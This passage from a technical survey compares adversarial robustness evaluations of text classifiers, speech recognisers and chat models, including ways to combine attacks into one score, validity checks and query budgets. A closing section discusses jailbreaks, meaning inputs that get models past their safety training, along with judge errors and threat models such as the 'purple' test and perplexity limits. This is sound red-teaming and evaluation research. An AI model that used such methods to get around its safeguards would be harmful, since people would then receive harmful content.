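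For each disturbance, Shah and colleagues calculate how many points the word error rate rises above the rate on clean speech. They then divide this rise by a measure of difficulty, so that errors on nearly clean audio count for more than errors on speech that is hard to hear. The difficulty is the average loss of quality according to PESQ and DNSMOS (a neural network that predicts human ratings), rescaled to a mean of 50. Slight resampling has a difficulty of 14.4 and the loudest white noise 100.9, so the same rise in errors counts seven times as much under resampling as under the noise.

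Errors in the quality measures carry over into this correction. When a recording plays at 87.5% of its normal speed, its difficulty is 17.6 according to DNSMOS but 85.7 according to PESQ, slightly more than for environmental noise at 0 dB. People follow slightly slowed speech easily. PESQ probably overstates the difficulty because the slowed recording no longer lines up with the original. The averaged difficulty is 50.7, which makes a model that fails on slow speech look better than it should.

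Shah and colleagues don't normalise the results for attacks, because each model gets different adversarial noise and the difficulty therefore varies between models. The table gives their results for nine English models. Canary and Parakeet are speech recognition models from Nvidia. All figures except those in the first column are increases, so lower is better.

| Model | Word error rate, clean | Ordinary disturbances, normalised | Universal perturbation | PGD on each recording |
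|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, transducer | 5.9% | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, CTC | 6.0% | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
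| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Robustness to noise did not predict robustness to attack, so a noise test can't replace an attack test, or the reverse. Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst under ordinary disturbances but had the smallest rise under PGD, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.3. The rankings also differed in Spanish, where Whisper large did best against noise and a small wav2vec 2.0 model did best against PGD.

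It is less certain that wav2vec 2.0 is more robust to attack. PGD is only one search method with one goal, and Olivier and Raj's targeted attack on a large wav2vec 2.0 model succeeded every time. The low figure for PGD may partly reflect how poorly PGD suits these models.

The models also rank differently under the two attacks. Whisper base was the hardest of the nine to fool with a universal perturbation and the easiest to fool with noise made for each recording. Shah and colleagues average the two columns, which gives Whisper large-v2 a rise of 29.9 points. An attacker who uses the more damaging attack on each recording would cause a rise of at least 53.6 points. The attack figures also average over four noise levels, so they mix attacks that people can hardly hear with attacks at 10 dB, where the noise has almost a third of the recording's norm.

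These averages can hide differences between speakers. On audiobooks, attacks raised Whisper large-v2's error rate significantly more for women than for men.

### How the evaluations compare

| | Input | Limit on the changes | New search on the tested model | Validity check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | Text | Set by each recipe or by the tester | Yes | Automatic constraints | Attack success rate or accuracy under attack |
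| OpenAttack | English and Chinese text | Set by each attack | Yes, except for two attacks that ignore the model | Automatic measures | Attack success rate, text quality and speed |
| TextFlint | English and Chinese text | Set by each transformation or attack | Only for the 16 attacks | People rated each type of transformation | Fall in performance |
| AdvGLUE | English text | 15% of words for word attacks | No | Five annotators for about two-thirds of the examples | Accuracy, with F1 for one task |
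| PromptRobust | Instructions in English | Set by each attack | Yes, except on GPT-4 | Survey of how acceptable the prompts were | Relative fall in performance |
| robust_speech | Recordings | SNR or l∞ | Yes, except for Kenansville | None by listeners | Word error rate or attack success rate |
| Speech Robust Bench | English and Spanish recordings | Four levels, with attacks at 40 to 10 dB | Only for the attacks | None by listeners | Rise in word error rate |

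Only AdvGLUE had several people label each attacked example, but it is also the only one that never attacks the tested model. A tester could combine human labeling with attacks on the tested model by running a toolkit with shared limits, then having annotators apply AdvGLUE's four-out-of-five rule to the successful examples. That would be expensive for thousands of texts but manageable for a sample of a few hundred.

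The published rankings are old, with AdvGLUE's original results stopping at models from 2021 and *PromptRobust*'s at models from 2023. Speech Robust Bench compared its results with the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public accuracy ranking that Canary 1B then led. That leaderboard has since grown to more than 60 models (The Decoder, *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*). AdvGLUE is still in use, and *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends it as part of a standard set of robustness tests. The survey also concludes that defences tuned to fixed attack settings often fail against adaptive attacks, a weakness that a fixed set of examples can't reveal.

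A second problem with older test sets is that a model may have seen them during training. Wang and colleagues keep AdvGLUE's test set on a server and publish only a development set, made from a tenth of the source sentences. But the hidden examples generated by attacks are edited versions of GLUE sentences that have been public, with their labels, for years. A model that has memorised an original sentence may answer the edited version correctly by recalling the original's label. Shah and colleagues have released most of their noisy recordings, so a developer could train on those too.

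Toolkits are less exposed to this problem because they make new edits for each model, and Shah and colleagues also compute their attacks anew each time. But the texts and recordings they edit are still public, so the safest test starts from material written or recorded after the model's training ended.

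## Combining several attacks on text or speech into one score

TextAttack runs one recipe at a time, and the attacks in robust_speech have different goals, so both packages give the tester a list of scores. For images, AutoAttack combines its four attacks into one score with the per-example union, which counts an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. This works because all four search the same perturbation set, the images within ε of the original. Published attacks on text rarely share a perturbation set, and attacks on speech share one only if the tester configures them to.

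### One perturbation set for every attack

Suppose attack A searches the set S_A(x) and attack B searches S_B(x). The union of their successes gives an upper bound on robust accuracy over

S_A(x) ∪ S_B(x),

which contains every change that either attack may make. If the two sets are the same, the result is simply a tighter bound for that set. If A searches only part of B's set, for example by changing one word where B may change three, the union describes B's set and A is just a narrower search. But if each set contains changes that the other forbids, the score belongs to a mixed threat model that nobody chose, and the looser limits may account for most of it.

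A union is therefore meaningful only if every example counted as a break lies in one stated set S(x). The set can be broad. For example, a tester could allow typing errors in up to 5% of the characters or synonyms for up to 10% of the words, then run one attack that only misspells words and another that only swaps them for synonyms.

Setting the same limits for two attacks doesn't guarantee that both stay within them. A genetic search builds new texts by mixing two parents. If the limit is three changed words and each parent has changed two different words, their child can have four changes. Yoo and colleagues found that the original genetic and particle swarm attacks did not check whether these mixed texts were within the limits, and added a check to both. Their genetic search tries up to 20 times to produce a permitted child and otherwise keeps one of the parents. It is safest to run one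 separate check on every finished text, whichever attack produced it.

### How a loose attack takes over a text ensemble

Suppose three attacks, A, B and C, edit ten reviews that a model classifies correctly. A and B strictly limit how much an edit can change a review's meaning, and C has no such limit. In the table, ● marks a valid example that fools the model and ○ marks an invalid one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy, all examples | Robust accuracy, valid examples |
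|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | | 70% | 70% |
| Attack B | | | ● | ● | | | | | | | 80% | 80% |
| Attack C | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | | 10% | 80% |
| Union | | | | | | | | | | | 10% | 50% |

If every example counts, the union is 10%, the same as C's score, so leaving out A and B would not change it. If only valid examples count, C is no better than B and the union is 50%.

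The order of the attacks matters too. AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds on it. If a text ensemble did the same and ran C first, A and B would run only on review 10, which neither can break. A validity check at the end would keep only C's examples for reviews 3 and 5, giving a score of 80%. A text ensemble should drop an input only after an example for it has passed the validity check.

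*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem. Its genetic attack, GAversary, lowered accuracy further than two existing attacks, BAE and A2T, but it changed nearly twice as many words, and the altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals. The paper recommends GAversary for tests where finding weaknesses matters more than staying faithful to the original text. The score from a union of all three attacks at these settings would not show how much of GAversary's contribution came from its search and how much from its extra edits.

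In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored a text ensemble with and without a validity check. They ran eight attacks on Jev, the decision model from TypeSafe, and counted a success if any attack changed a correct decision. They then showed each altered text to two other language models, without the reference answer, and kept the success only if both models gave the reference answer. The table shows success rates before and after this check for film reviews and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The query counts are averages over these two datasets and two others.

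| Attack | Kind of edit | Film reviews, before / after | Knowledge questions, before / after | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 94.9% / 59.2% | 95.1% / 28.4% | 5,756 |
| Particle swarm | Words | 64.3% / 13.3% | 92.2% / 19.1% | 2,027 |
| TextFooler | Words | 30.6% / 12.2% | 83.8% / 6.9% | 329 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 22.4% / 18.4% | 52.9% / 11.8% | 115 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 12.2% / 1.0% | 25.5% / 2.0% | 11 |
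| PromptAttack, version S2 | Sentence | 8.2% / 6.1% | 4.9% / 0.5% | 16 |
| PromptAttack, version S3 | Sentence | 4.1% / 3.1% | 7.8% / 2.5% | 14 |
| StressTest | Sentence | 0.0% / 0.0% | 8.3% / 3.4% | 13 |
| Any of the eight | | 96.9% / 70.4% | 99.5% / 52.0% | |

Before the check, the other seven attacks add only 2 points to Charmer's 94.9% on film reviews. After it, they add 11.2 points on film reviews and 23.6 on the knowledge questions. The check also changes how the attacks rank, since particle swarm search succeeded on nearly three times as many film reviews as DeepWordBug before the check but on fewer after it.

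These attacks make very different edits, so their original limits do not define a single set of permitted edits. Instead, an edit is permitted if both checking models still give the reference answer. This check makes the resulting success rates too low for three reasons. Most of the attacks return one finished text per input and do not resume the search if that text fails the check. The checking models may be fooled by the same edit as Jev, and they may be unable to answer a hard knowledge question even in its original form. The check can also permit edits that change a text's meaning without changing its label, so Lan and colleagues reviewed meaning separately before they chose their final test set.

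A union also counts chance changes in a model's answers as successes. If a model gives a different answer to a repeated input 1% of the time, its answer will change at least once in eight attempts for 7.7% of inputs. Lan and colleagues measured this effect by sending every unaltered input to Jev eight times. No decisions about film reviews changed, but 10% of the 30 decisions about security incidents did. This equals the checked success rate of all the attacks on that group, so the edits may not have caused any of those successes.

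### Which parts of AutoAttack carry over

| Part of AutoAttack | Recordings | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Works, with a transcript loss where needed | Has no text to step to |
| DLR loss | Needs at least three classes, or four if targeted | The same |
| FAB | Suits classifiers, but not whole transcripts | Has no continuous boundary to approach |
| Square Attack's random search | Works with new moves | Works with new moves |
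| Per-example union | Works under one noise limit | Works under one set of edit rules, with a validity check |

Most of the entries in the table follow from the attacks' formulas, and few of them have been put to an experimental test.

#### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD needs little adjustment for recordings. A limit on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) caps the noise in proportion to the recording's norm, so each recording gets its own step size. At 30 dB, a recording with a norm of 20 allows noise with a norm of up to 0.63. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice that limit, or 1.26, and halves it as usual. To attack a transcript, the tester replaces the classifier's loss with CTC loss or teacher-forced cross-entropy.

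Auto-PGD can't be applied directly to words, because a gradient step ends at a point that matches no word. Its rule for halving the step size might still help an attack such as TextGrad, which adjusts probabilities and can project them back to valid values. But TextGrad estimates its loss from random samples of text, so the estimate can rise from one step to the next by chance. A rule that counts successful steps would therefore need to average the loss over many samples.

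#### The DLR loss with two classes

A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative has too few logits for either form of the DLR loss. A three-class task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, allows only the untargeted form. The targeted form works with four news topics, but the attack has only three wrong classes to target instead of nine.

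With two classes, no loss computed from the logits alone can be unaffected by both shifting and rescaling them and still give an attack a useful gradient. If adding a constant to both logits leaves the loss unchanged, the loss can depend only on their difference d. If multiplying both by a positive constant also leaves it unchanged, it must have the same value for d, 2d and 100d, so it depends only on which logit is larger. The loss is then constant on each side of the decision boundary, so its gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction.

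The tester can use the plain difference between the two logits, which is Carlini and Wagner's loss. If a developer multiplies the logits by 200, the gradient becomes 200 times as long but keeps its direction. However, this loss replaces cross-entropy without adding a second attack. With two classes, Croce and Hein's formula for the gradient of cross-entropy reduces to

(1 − p_y) · ∇(z_other − z_y),

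where z_y is the correct class's logit and p_y its probability. This points the same way as the gradient of the logit difference. Each loss also rises whenever the other does, so Auto-PGD takes the same steps with both, apart from rounding errors. The two versions of Auto-PGD, which do most of AutoAttack's work on images, thus become a single attack on a two-class task. Any variety has to come from different starting points or different kinds of search.

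#### FAB and Square Attack

FAB looks for the nearest point on the boundary between two classes, and in text that point almost never corresponds to a sentence. Recordings don't have this problem, so FAB could find the quietest noise that changes the output of a model that sorts recordings into classes. It is harder to use on models that transcribe speech, because thousands of slightly different wrong transcripts surround the right one and FAB has no rule for choosing among them. Carlini and Wagner's attack already does something similar for a chosen phrase, by searching for quiet noise that makes the model transcribe it.

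FAB's examples are also fragile. Croce and Hein left it out of their tests on randomised defences because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that after a small variation they no longer fool the model. Saving a recording rounds its samples, which could have the same effect, so the tester should score the saved file.

Square Attack's trial and error works on any input for which the tester can define a random change. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses a similar method on the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack picks six character positions at random, tries a space in each, and selects the position where the space raises the loss most.

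For a recording, the natural counterpart of the squares in Square Attack is a short burst of noise in a random band of frequencies. This would probably be a weak attack, because a limit on SNR is an l2 limit, and Square Attack does less well under l2 even on images. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, it left 80.92% robust accuracy, compared with 69.24% for the union of the attacks. The genetic search on recordings, which also uses no gradients, was weak too. An ensemble would include the noise bursts as a check for gradient masking.

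### RobTest's separate scores

RobTest, a toolkit introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2023, gives a model a separate score for each of eight kinds of edit, from typing errors to irrelevant additions, instead of a single score for the union of attacks.

Each dimension can be tested at three levels of access:

- Rule-based attacks know nothing about the model and apply preset edits.
- Score-based attacks hide each word in turn, see how far the model's confidence falls and edit the most important words.
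- Gradient-based attacks rank the words with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the real one.

Using gradients gave no advantage in pilot tests, so the main experiments used only the first two levels. They tested two sizes of the language model RoBERTa on film reviews, news and abusive comments, with 1,000 texts from each dataset. The larger model was more robust in every dimension on the film reviews.

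RobTest measures robustness at several degrees of change and gives the small changes more weight, because large ones are more often invalid. Let θ₁ to θₙ be the scores from the largest degree to the smallest. The calculation starts with V₁ = θ₁ and continues with

V_t = β · V_{t−1} + (1 − β) · θ_t,

where β is 0.5. With five degrees, the smallest gets half the weight, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and the two largest a sixteenth each. Suppose a model scores 80%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 5% as the changes grow. Its final score is 59.7%, while a plain average would be 37%.

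The paper states that a smaller β gives more weight to heavily changed texts, which would suit high-risk uses. The formula does the opposite. When β is 0.2, the smallest degree of change alone gets 80% of the weight, so a tester who followed the advice would make the score more lenient.

Every dimension also gets the same weight, although synonym edits are invalid far more often than inflection edits. Chen and colleagues suggest using human validity ratings as weights in future, which would correct this.

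A tester can't simply merge RobTest's eight scores into a union at, say, the 10% level, because 10% refers to characters, words or embedding distance depending on the dimension. To form a union, the tester has to write all three limits into one definition of S(x) and accept that they are not equally strict.

### Average and worst case

RobTest generates at least 100 altered versions of every text at each degree and reports two scores for each dimension. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model gets every version right, which corresponds to robust accuracy under attack. The average score is the share of versions the model gets right, averaged over the texts.

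Average and worst-case scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose each review has 100 altered versions. Model A fails on one version of every review, while model B fails on all versions of half the reviews and none of the rest. A has an average score of 99% and a worst-case score of 0%, while B scores 50% on both. A is the better choice if the edits represent ordinary writers' mistakes, since those writers don't pick the one version that fails, but B is better against an attacker who can try all 100.

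A worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each text the tester tries. If each version independently has a 1% chance of fooling the model, the chance that none of them does is 37% with 100 versions and 0.004% with 1,000. The average score is 99% in both cases. Worst-case scores based on random edits are therefore comparable only when the number of versions is the same.

Chen and colleagues value the average because most attacks push the worst-case score close to zero at high degrees of change, so it no longer separates models. This justifies reporting the average but not using it as a measure of security. Setting smaller limits on the change or counting the queries needed can also separate weak models, without assuming that the attacker chooses attacks at random.

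Their results also give a reason to combine attacks that have different levels of access to the model. Score-based attacks lowered the average score more, as expected of attacks that can identify the important words, but rule-based attacks lowered the worst-case score more. Chen and colleagues suggest that score-based attacks edit only the important words and so search a smaller part of the perturbation set. An attack with less information about the model can therefore break inputs that an attack with more information misses.

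### Four attacks on speech classifiers

In October 2026, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues published a score for a union of attacks on speech models in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. They trained wav2vec 2.0 so that added noise disturbs its internal representations less, then froze it and trained a small linear classifier for each of four tasks: spotting keywords, recognising what a speaker wants, identifying the speaker and recognising emotion.

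All four attacks add noise at an SNR of at least 30 dB, run for 50 steps with two restarts and send the gradient through the whole system:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy raises the usual loss.
- The normalised-margin attack pushes the representation across the nearest boundary between two classes.
- The displacement attack moves the representation as far as possible from its original position, whatever the classifier answers.
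- The masking attack shapes the noise so that the speech hides it.

The second and third are adaptive attacks that target the two things the defence tries to improve. The distance to a boundary is the gap between two logits divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. Suppose the correct class's logit is 1 higher than class B's and 2 higher than class C's, and the norms are 1 for B and 4 for C. The boundary with B is 1 away and the boundary with C is 0.5 away, so the attack moves toward C even though B has the higher logit. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the distance, just as it doesn't change the DLR loss. The formula also works with two classes because it uses the weights as well as the logits.

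The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on the finished model.

| Task | Unaltered recordings | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Normalised margin | Displacement | Masking | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 92.3% | 69.5% | 68.4% | 76.7% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Intent | 91.6% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 66.7% |
| Speaker | 83.6% | 40.5% | 42.2% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 37.7% |
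| Emotion | 64.0% | 34.7% | 32.1% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 29.6% |

Robust accuracy under the union of attacks is between 1.0 and 2.8 points lower than under the best single attack, and the best attack differs between tasks. Using Auto-PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by 6.4 points on the intent task. Mousavi and colleagues don't report how much each attack adds, but on the keyword task the displacement and masking attacks together can have added at most 1.0 point to what the normalised-margin attack found.

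The masking attack obeys the same 30 dB limit as the others, so it meets the condition for a union, but it only adds another way to search the same set of sounds. Masking is dangerous mainly because it hides louder noise. Schönherr and colleagues' masked noise averaged about 20 dB, which the 30 dB limit excludes. A tester who wants to cover such sounds should define a second perturbation set with masking thresholds, run every attack inside it and report a second score.

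All four attacks follow gradients, so the ensemble lacks a gradient-free attack like Square Attack. Mousavi and colleagues confirmed that more steps and restarts did not lower the accuracy further. This makes it less likely that the attacks stopped too early, but accuracy also levels off when masked gradients mislead an attack.

A union counts an input as broken if any attack breaks it, which suits tasks where each answer is right or wrong. A transcript can be wrong to any degree, so the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose attack A gives three recordings word error rates of 20%, 90% and 10%, and attack B gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The average is 40% for A and 33% for B. Taking the worse result for each recording gives 60%, 90% and 10%, an average of 53%. The tester can instead count a transcript as broken if its error rate is above 50%. Each attack then breaks one recording,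 and the union breaks two. Either rule works if the tester chooses it beforehand. The union can also include targeted attacks, provided the tester scores their output against the words actually spoken, because an attack that fails to produce its chosen phrase may still ruin the transcript.

### Query budgets and the choice of attacks

Charmer had the highest success rate in Lan and colleagues' ensemble, but it used 50 times as many queries as DeepWordBug. The attacks did not have equal query budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which one searches better. This matters a great deal when a tester has to decide which attacks to keep, but less for the union of the attacks, because extra queries can only tighten the bound.

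Running the attacks in the right order can save many queries. DeepWordBug found valid examples for 18.4% of the film reviews, using about 115 queries per review. If the ensemble runs it first and drops those reviews, Charmer has 18.4% fewer to attack. Charmer uses an average of 5,756 queries per review, so this saves about 1,060 queries per review across the full set, while DeepWordBug adds 115. The real saving is probably smaller, because the reviews that DeepWordBug can break are likely to take Charmer fewer queries than average.

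Different attacks work best when the tester can make very few queries. Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word before the first edit, so a tester with 150 queries can't finish ranking a 200-word review. Yoo and colleagues found that editing words in random order, or ranking them by gradient, did better at first for this reason. On Yelp reviews, gradient ranking needed 55 queries per successful attack and deletion ranking needed 189, with almost the same success rate. PWWS, a common choice in tests of defences, needed more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of 15 settings, and greedy search had a success rate 2.5% higher on average.

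A tester should choose which attacks to add by the number of new valid breaks they find per query, as AutoAE does for images. Giving every attack an equal share wastes queries. In the largest l1 ensemble that Scionis and colleagues built, two versions of Auto-PGD received 9,000 of the 12,000 queries and an attack called FMN only 300, because giving FMN more queries rarely produced a smaller change. Targeted runs also take a lot of computation when a classifier has many classes. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports an untargeted version of Auto-PGD that is almost as effective as the targeted one and takes little computation. It looks useful for speaker identification, where nine targets cover only a few of the possible wrong answers.

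Whatever rule testers use to choose attacks, they should base the choice on results from several models. Scionis and colleagues selected their attacks on 17 image models, and the ensembles came almost as close to the attack frontier on 13 others, with a gap of less than 0.4 percentage points. Text attacks may not transfer as well. SCPN and StressTest had success rates of 5.4% and 5.9% on Jev, so a tester who trimmed the ensemble on Jev alone would probably have cut both. But when Lan and colleagues sent the label-checked texts made on Jev to another decision model, Bosun, the rates rose to 12.5% and 10.7%.

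## Language models that write free text

In nearly every evaluation so far, the input had a correct answer and the attacker had to make the model get it wrong. Even PromptRobust, which attacked models that follow instructions, used tasks with known answers. Safety tests of chat models instead start from a request that the model should refuse, such as one for a phishing email. They test whether any input can make the model produce harmful content. Researchers call an input that gets past a model's safety training a jailbreak.

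Let q be the harmful request, z the text that the attacker sends and f(z) the model's response. A judge J, which may be a person or a program, returns 1 if the response is a harmful answer to q and 0 if it isn't. The attack succeeds with any text z for which

J(q, f(z)) = 1.

The condition z ∈ S(x) no longer applies when an attack tries to make a language model write harmful content. A ban on such content covers every input, so z doesn't have to resemble an original input x. An altered image does have to stay close to the original because the correct answer depends on the image. If a photograph of a cat is replaced with one of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct.

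To decide whether an attack on a free-text model is valid, the tester checks whether the response is harmful, rather than whether an edited input still deserves its original label. A failed attack still gives only an upper bound on robustness. A judge that flags harmless responses can push the measured robustness below the true value, as invalid examples do for text classifiers.

### The argument that progress has stalled

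*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks and defences for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for classifiers. It lists seven difficulties, six of which apply to jailbreaks. The other, the difficulty of saying what a model's training data contains, matters more for privacy research.

Jailbreaks are hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and there is no useful limit on what the attacker can do. Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model, since an attacker who wants only the forbidden information doesn't care about damage to the model's other abilities. It is also unclear which successes should count, because a model that repeats harmful text the attacker supplied has revealed no new weakness.

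Adversarial problems are hard to solve for models that write free text because no loss function measures harm. Automatic attacks optimise a substitute, such as the probability of an agreeable opening phrase, and must search over words, where gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues add that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, so a failed automatic search is weak evidence about the worst case. Defenders are unlikely to get a certified bound, because a proof has to cover a defined set of inputs and free-text attacks have no clear one.

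Evaluation depends on judges, which make mistakes and can be attacked themselves. A defence that filters responses with a program similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Many leading models also run on company servers and change without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress, because even small changes to images remain an unsolved problem. Their paper's full title goes further, stating that the field "is not making any progress". Their premises support a weaker claim, that nobody can measure progress reliably. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but distinguish this average improvement from security in the worst case. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that defences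 that did well in fixed tests have later failed against adaptive attacks.

The premise that automatic attacks are weak is now dated. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on five models, and the best automatic one succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests within 100 queries. That figure relies on a single automatic judge, so the argument about evaluation applies to it too.

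Rando and colleagues also answer several objections:

- Unlimited attackers are the real security problem, and small pixel changes were only ever a stand-in for it. Rando and colleagues agree that this may explain the shift, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure.
- Preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain content in every context. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so "never" is hard to define and to check.
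- Several layers of safeguards might make failures rare enough. They accept that such systems protect users, but complex and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.

### Simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, make a similar diagnosis and describe an early version of Rando and colleagues' paper as complementary to theirs, but they put more weight on a remedy. Current tests don't separate whether a model's developer trained it to refuse something from whether it keeps refusing under attack. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models never had a rule against it.

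They propose studying narrow problems alongside the broad one. A tester could check only whether a model uses slurs, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. A developer could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives one particular hidden input. The tester would then know that a successful attack exists, as with the planted examples used to test attacks on image models. For image models, it is a warning sign when an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. That sign doesn't work for chat models, and the hidden input would replace it.

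Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards with shared settings and more research on open models, whose versions stay fixed. Rando and colleagues conclude with similar advice. They accept loosely defined attacks as demonstrations of real danger, but recommend formal, limited problems for research aimed at scientific understanding.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, had already tried an objective of this kind. A response counted as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", so a text search could replace the judge. They trained three models to avoid the word, and all three did so on all 285 test questions. Under an automatic attack, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. A vague definition of "unsafe" can't explain this failure. However, the same text search could be used to block every response containing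 "purple", which would be a perfect defence, so the result is informative only about defences that work without such a filter.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow problems may draw attention away from real threats. Image defences that resisted small pixel changes failed against simple colour changes, and people have found weaknesses in chat models that automatic attacks missed. Narrow tests are therefore better for comparing search methods than for deciding whether a product is safe.

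### Putting a limit back on the input

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, keep the broad goal but restrict what the attacker may send. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. The probability of a token is the number of times it followed the previous token, divided by the number of times the previous token occurred, with a small adjustment for pairs that never occurred. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs with probabilities P₁ to P₇, the perplexity is

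(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

A prompt is within the limit if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every window of the text. If six pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a million, the perplexity is about 373, so one very odd pair is acceptable. The threshold is deliberately loose and accepts 99.9% of ordinary text.

The perplexity limit makes attacks comparable by giving them all the same perturbation set, which no longer depends on an original input. The limit is also the same for every model under test, whereas perplexity calculated by each tested model would vary. On average over ten models, the strongest of five attacks succeeded on 89% of requests without the limit and still succeeded on 82% with it. The limit reflects the constraints on real attackers only where a provider runs such a filter.

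### Which judge decides

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested language models for harmful output. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging program.

Wan and colleagues then gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automatic judges. The responses came from two chat models under one attack, and one of the researchers labelled them all by hand. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers and four were prompts that asked GPT-4o for a verdict. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was safer:

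| Judge | Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Attack success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful responses from Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation. The moderation tool, which receives the response without the request, flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the moderation tool showed a statistically significant difference between the models, so the significance test did not guard against a judge that repeats the same mistake.

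All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, and they rejected 918 of those. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher had labelled harmful. A high rate of agreement can therefore hide disagreement about the cases that decide the score. The labels come from one person and may be wrong, so they serve only as a reference point.

The settings of a single judge also affect the measured success rate. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5 did. The judge also needs to see the right request. In *SoK* (2025), the success rate that the HarmBench classifier measured on one attack's saved responses changed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it saw the original request or the attacker's rewritten version. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o classified 12.1% of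 190 responses as complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2, using the same instructions, classified 4.7% that way.

#### What judge errors do to a score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how errors distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and u the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected score is

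measured rate = t·α + u·(1 − α).

Suppose 50% of each of two models' responses are harmful, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. For model A, the judge identifies 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. For model B, it identifies 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks much less safe, but the difference comes entirely from the kind of mistake the judge makes on each model's responses.

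A tester who has estimated t and u from human labels can also solve the formula for α: α = (measured rate − u) / (t − u). For model B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which is the correct 50%. The tester needs separate estimates of t and u for each model and each attack, because the errors differ.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges performed only slightly better than chance. This is partly because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Averaging the judges did not solve the problem, and on some types of request the judges agreed with each other and were wrong.

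The same study corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of judge-flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed, since people never labelled those.

The requests in a test need checking as well as the model's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test. They found that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was plainly allowed. The test still counts a model as broken if it answers the two allowed requests.

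### How many answers to draw

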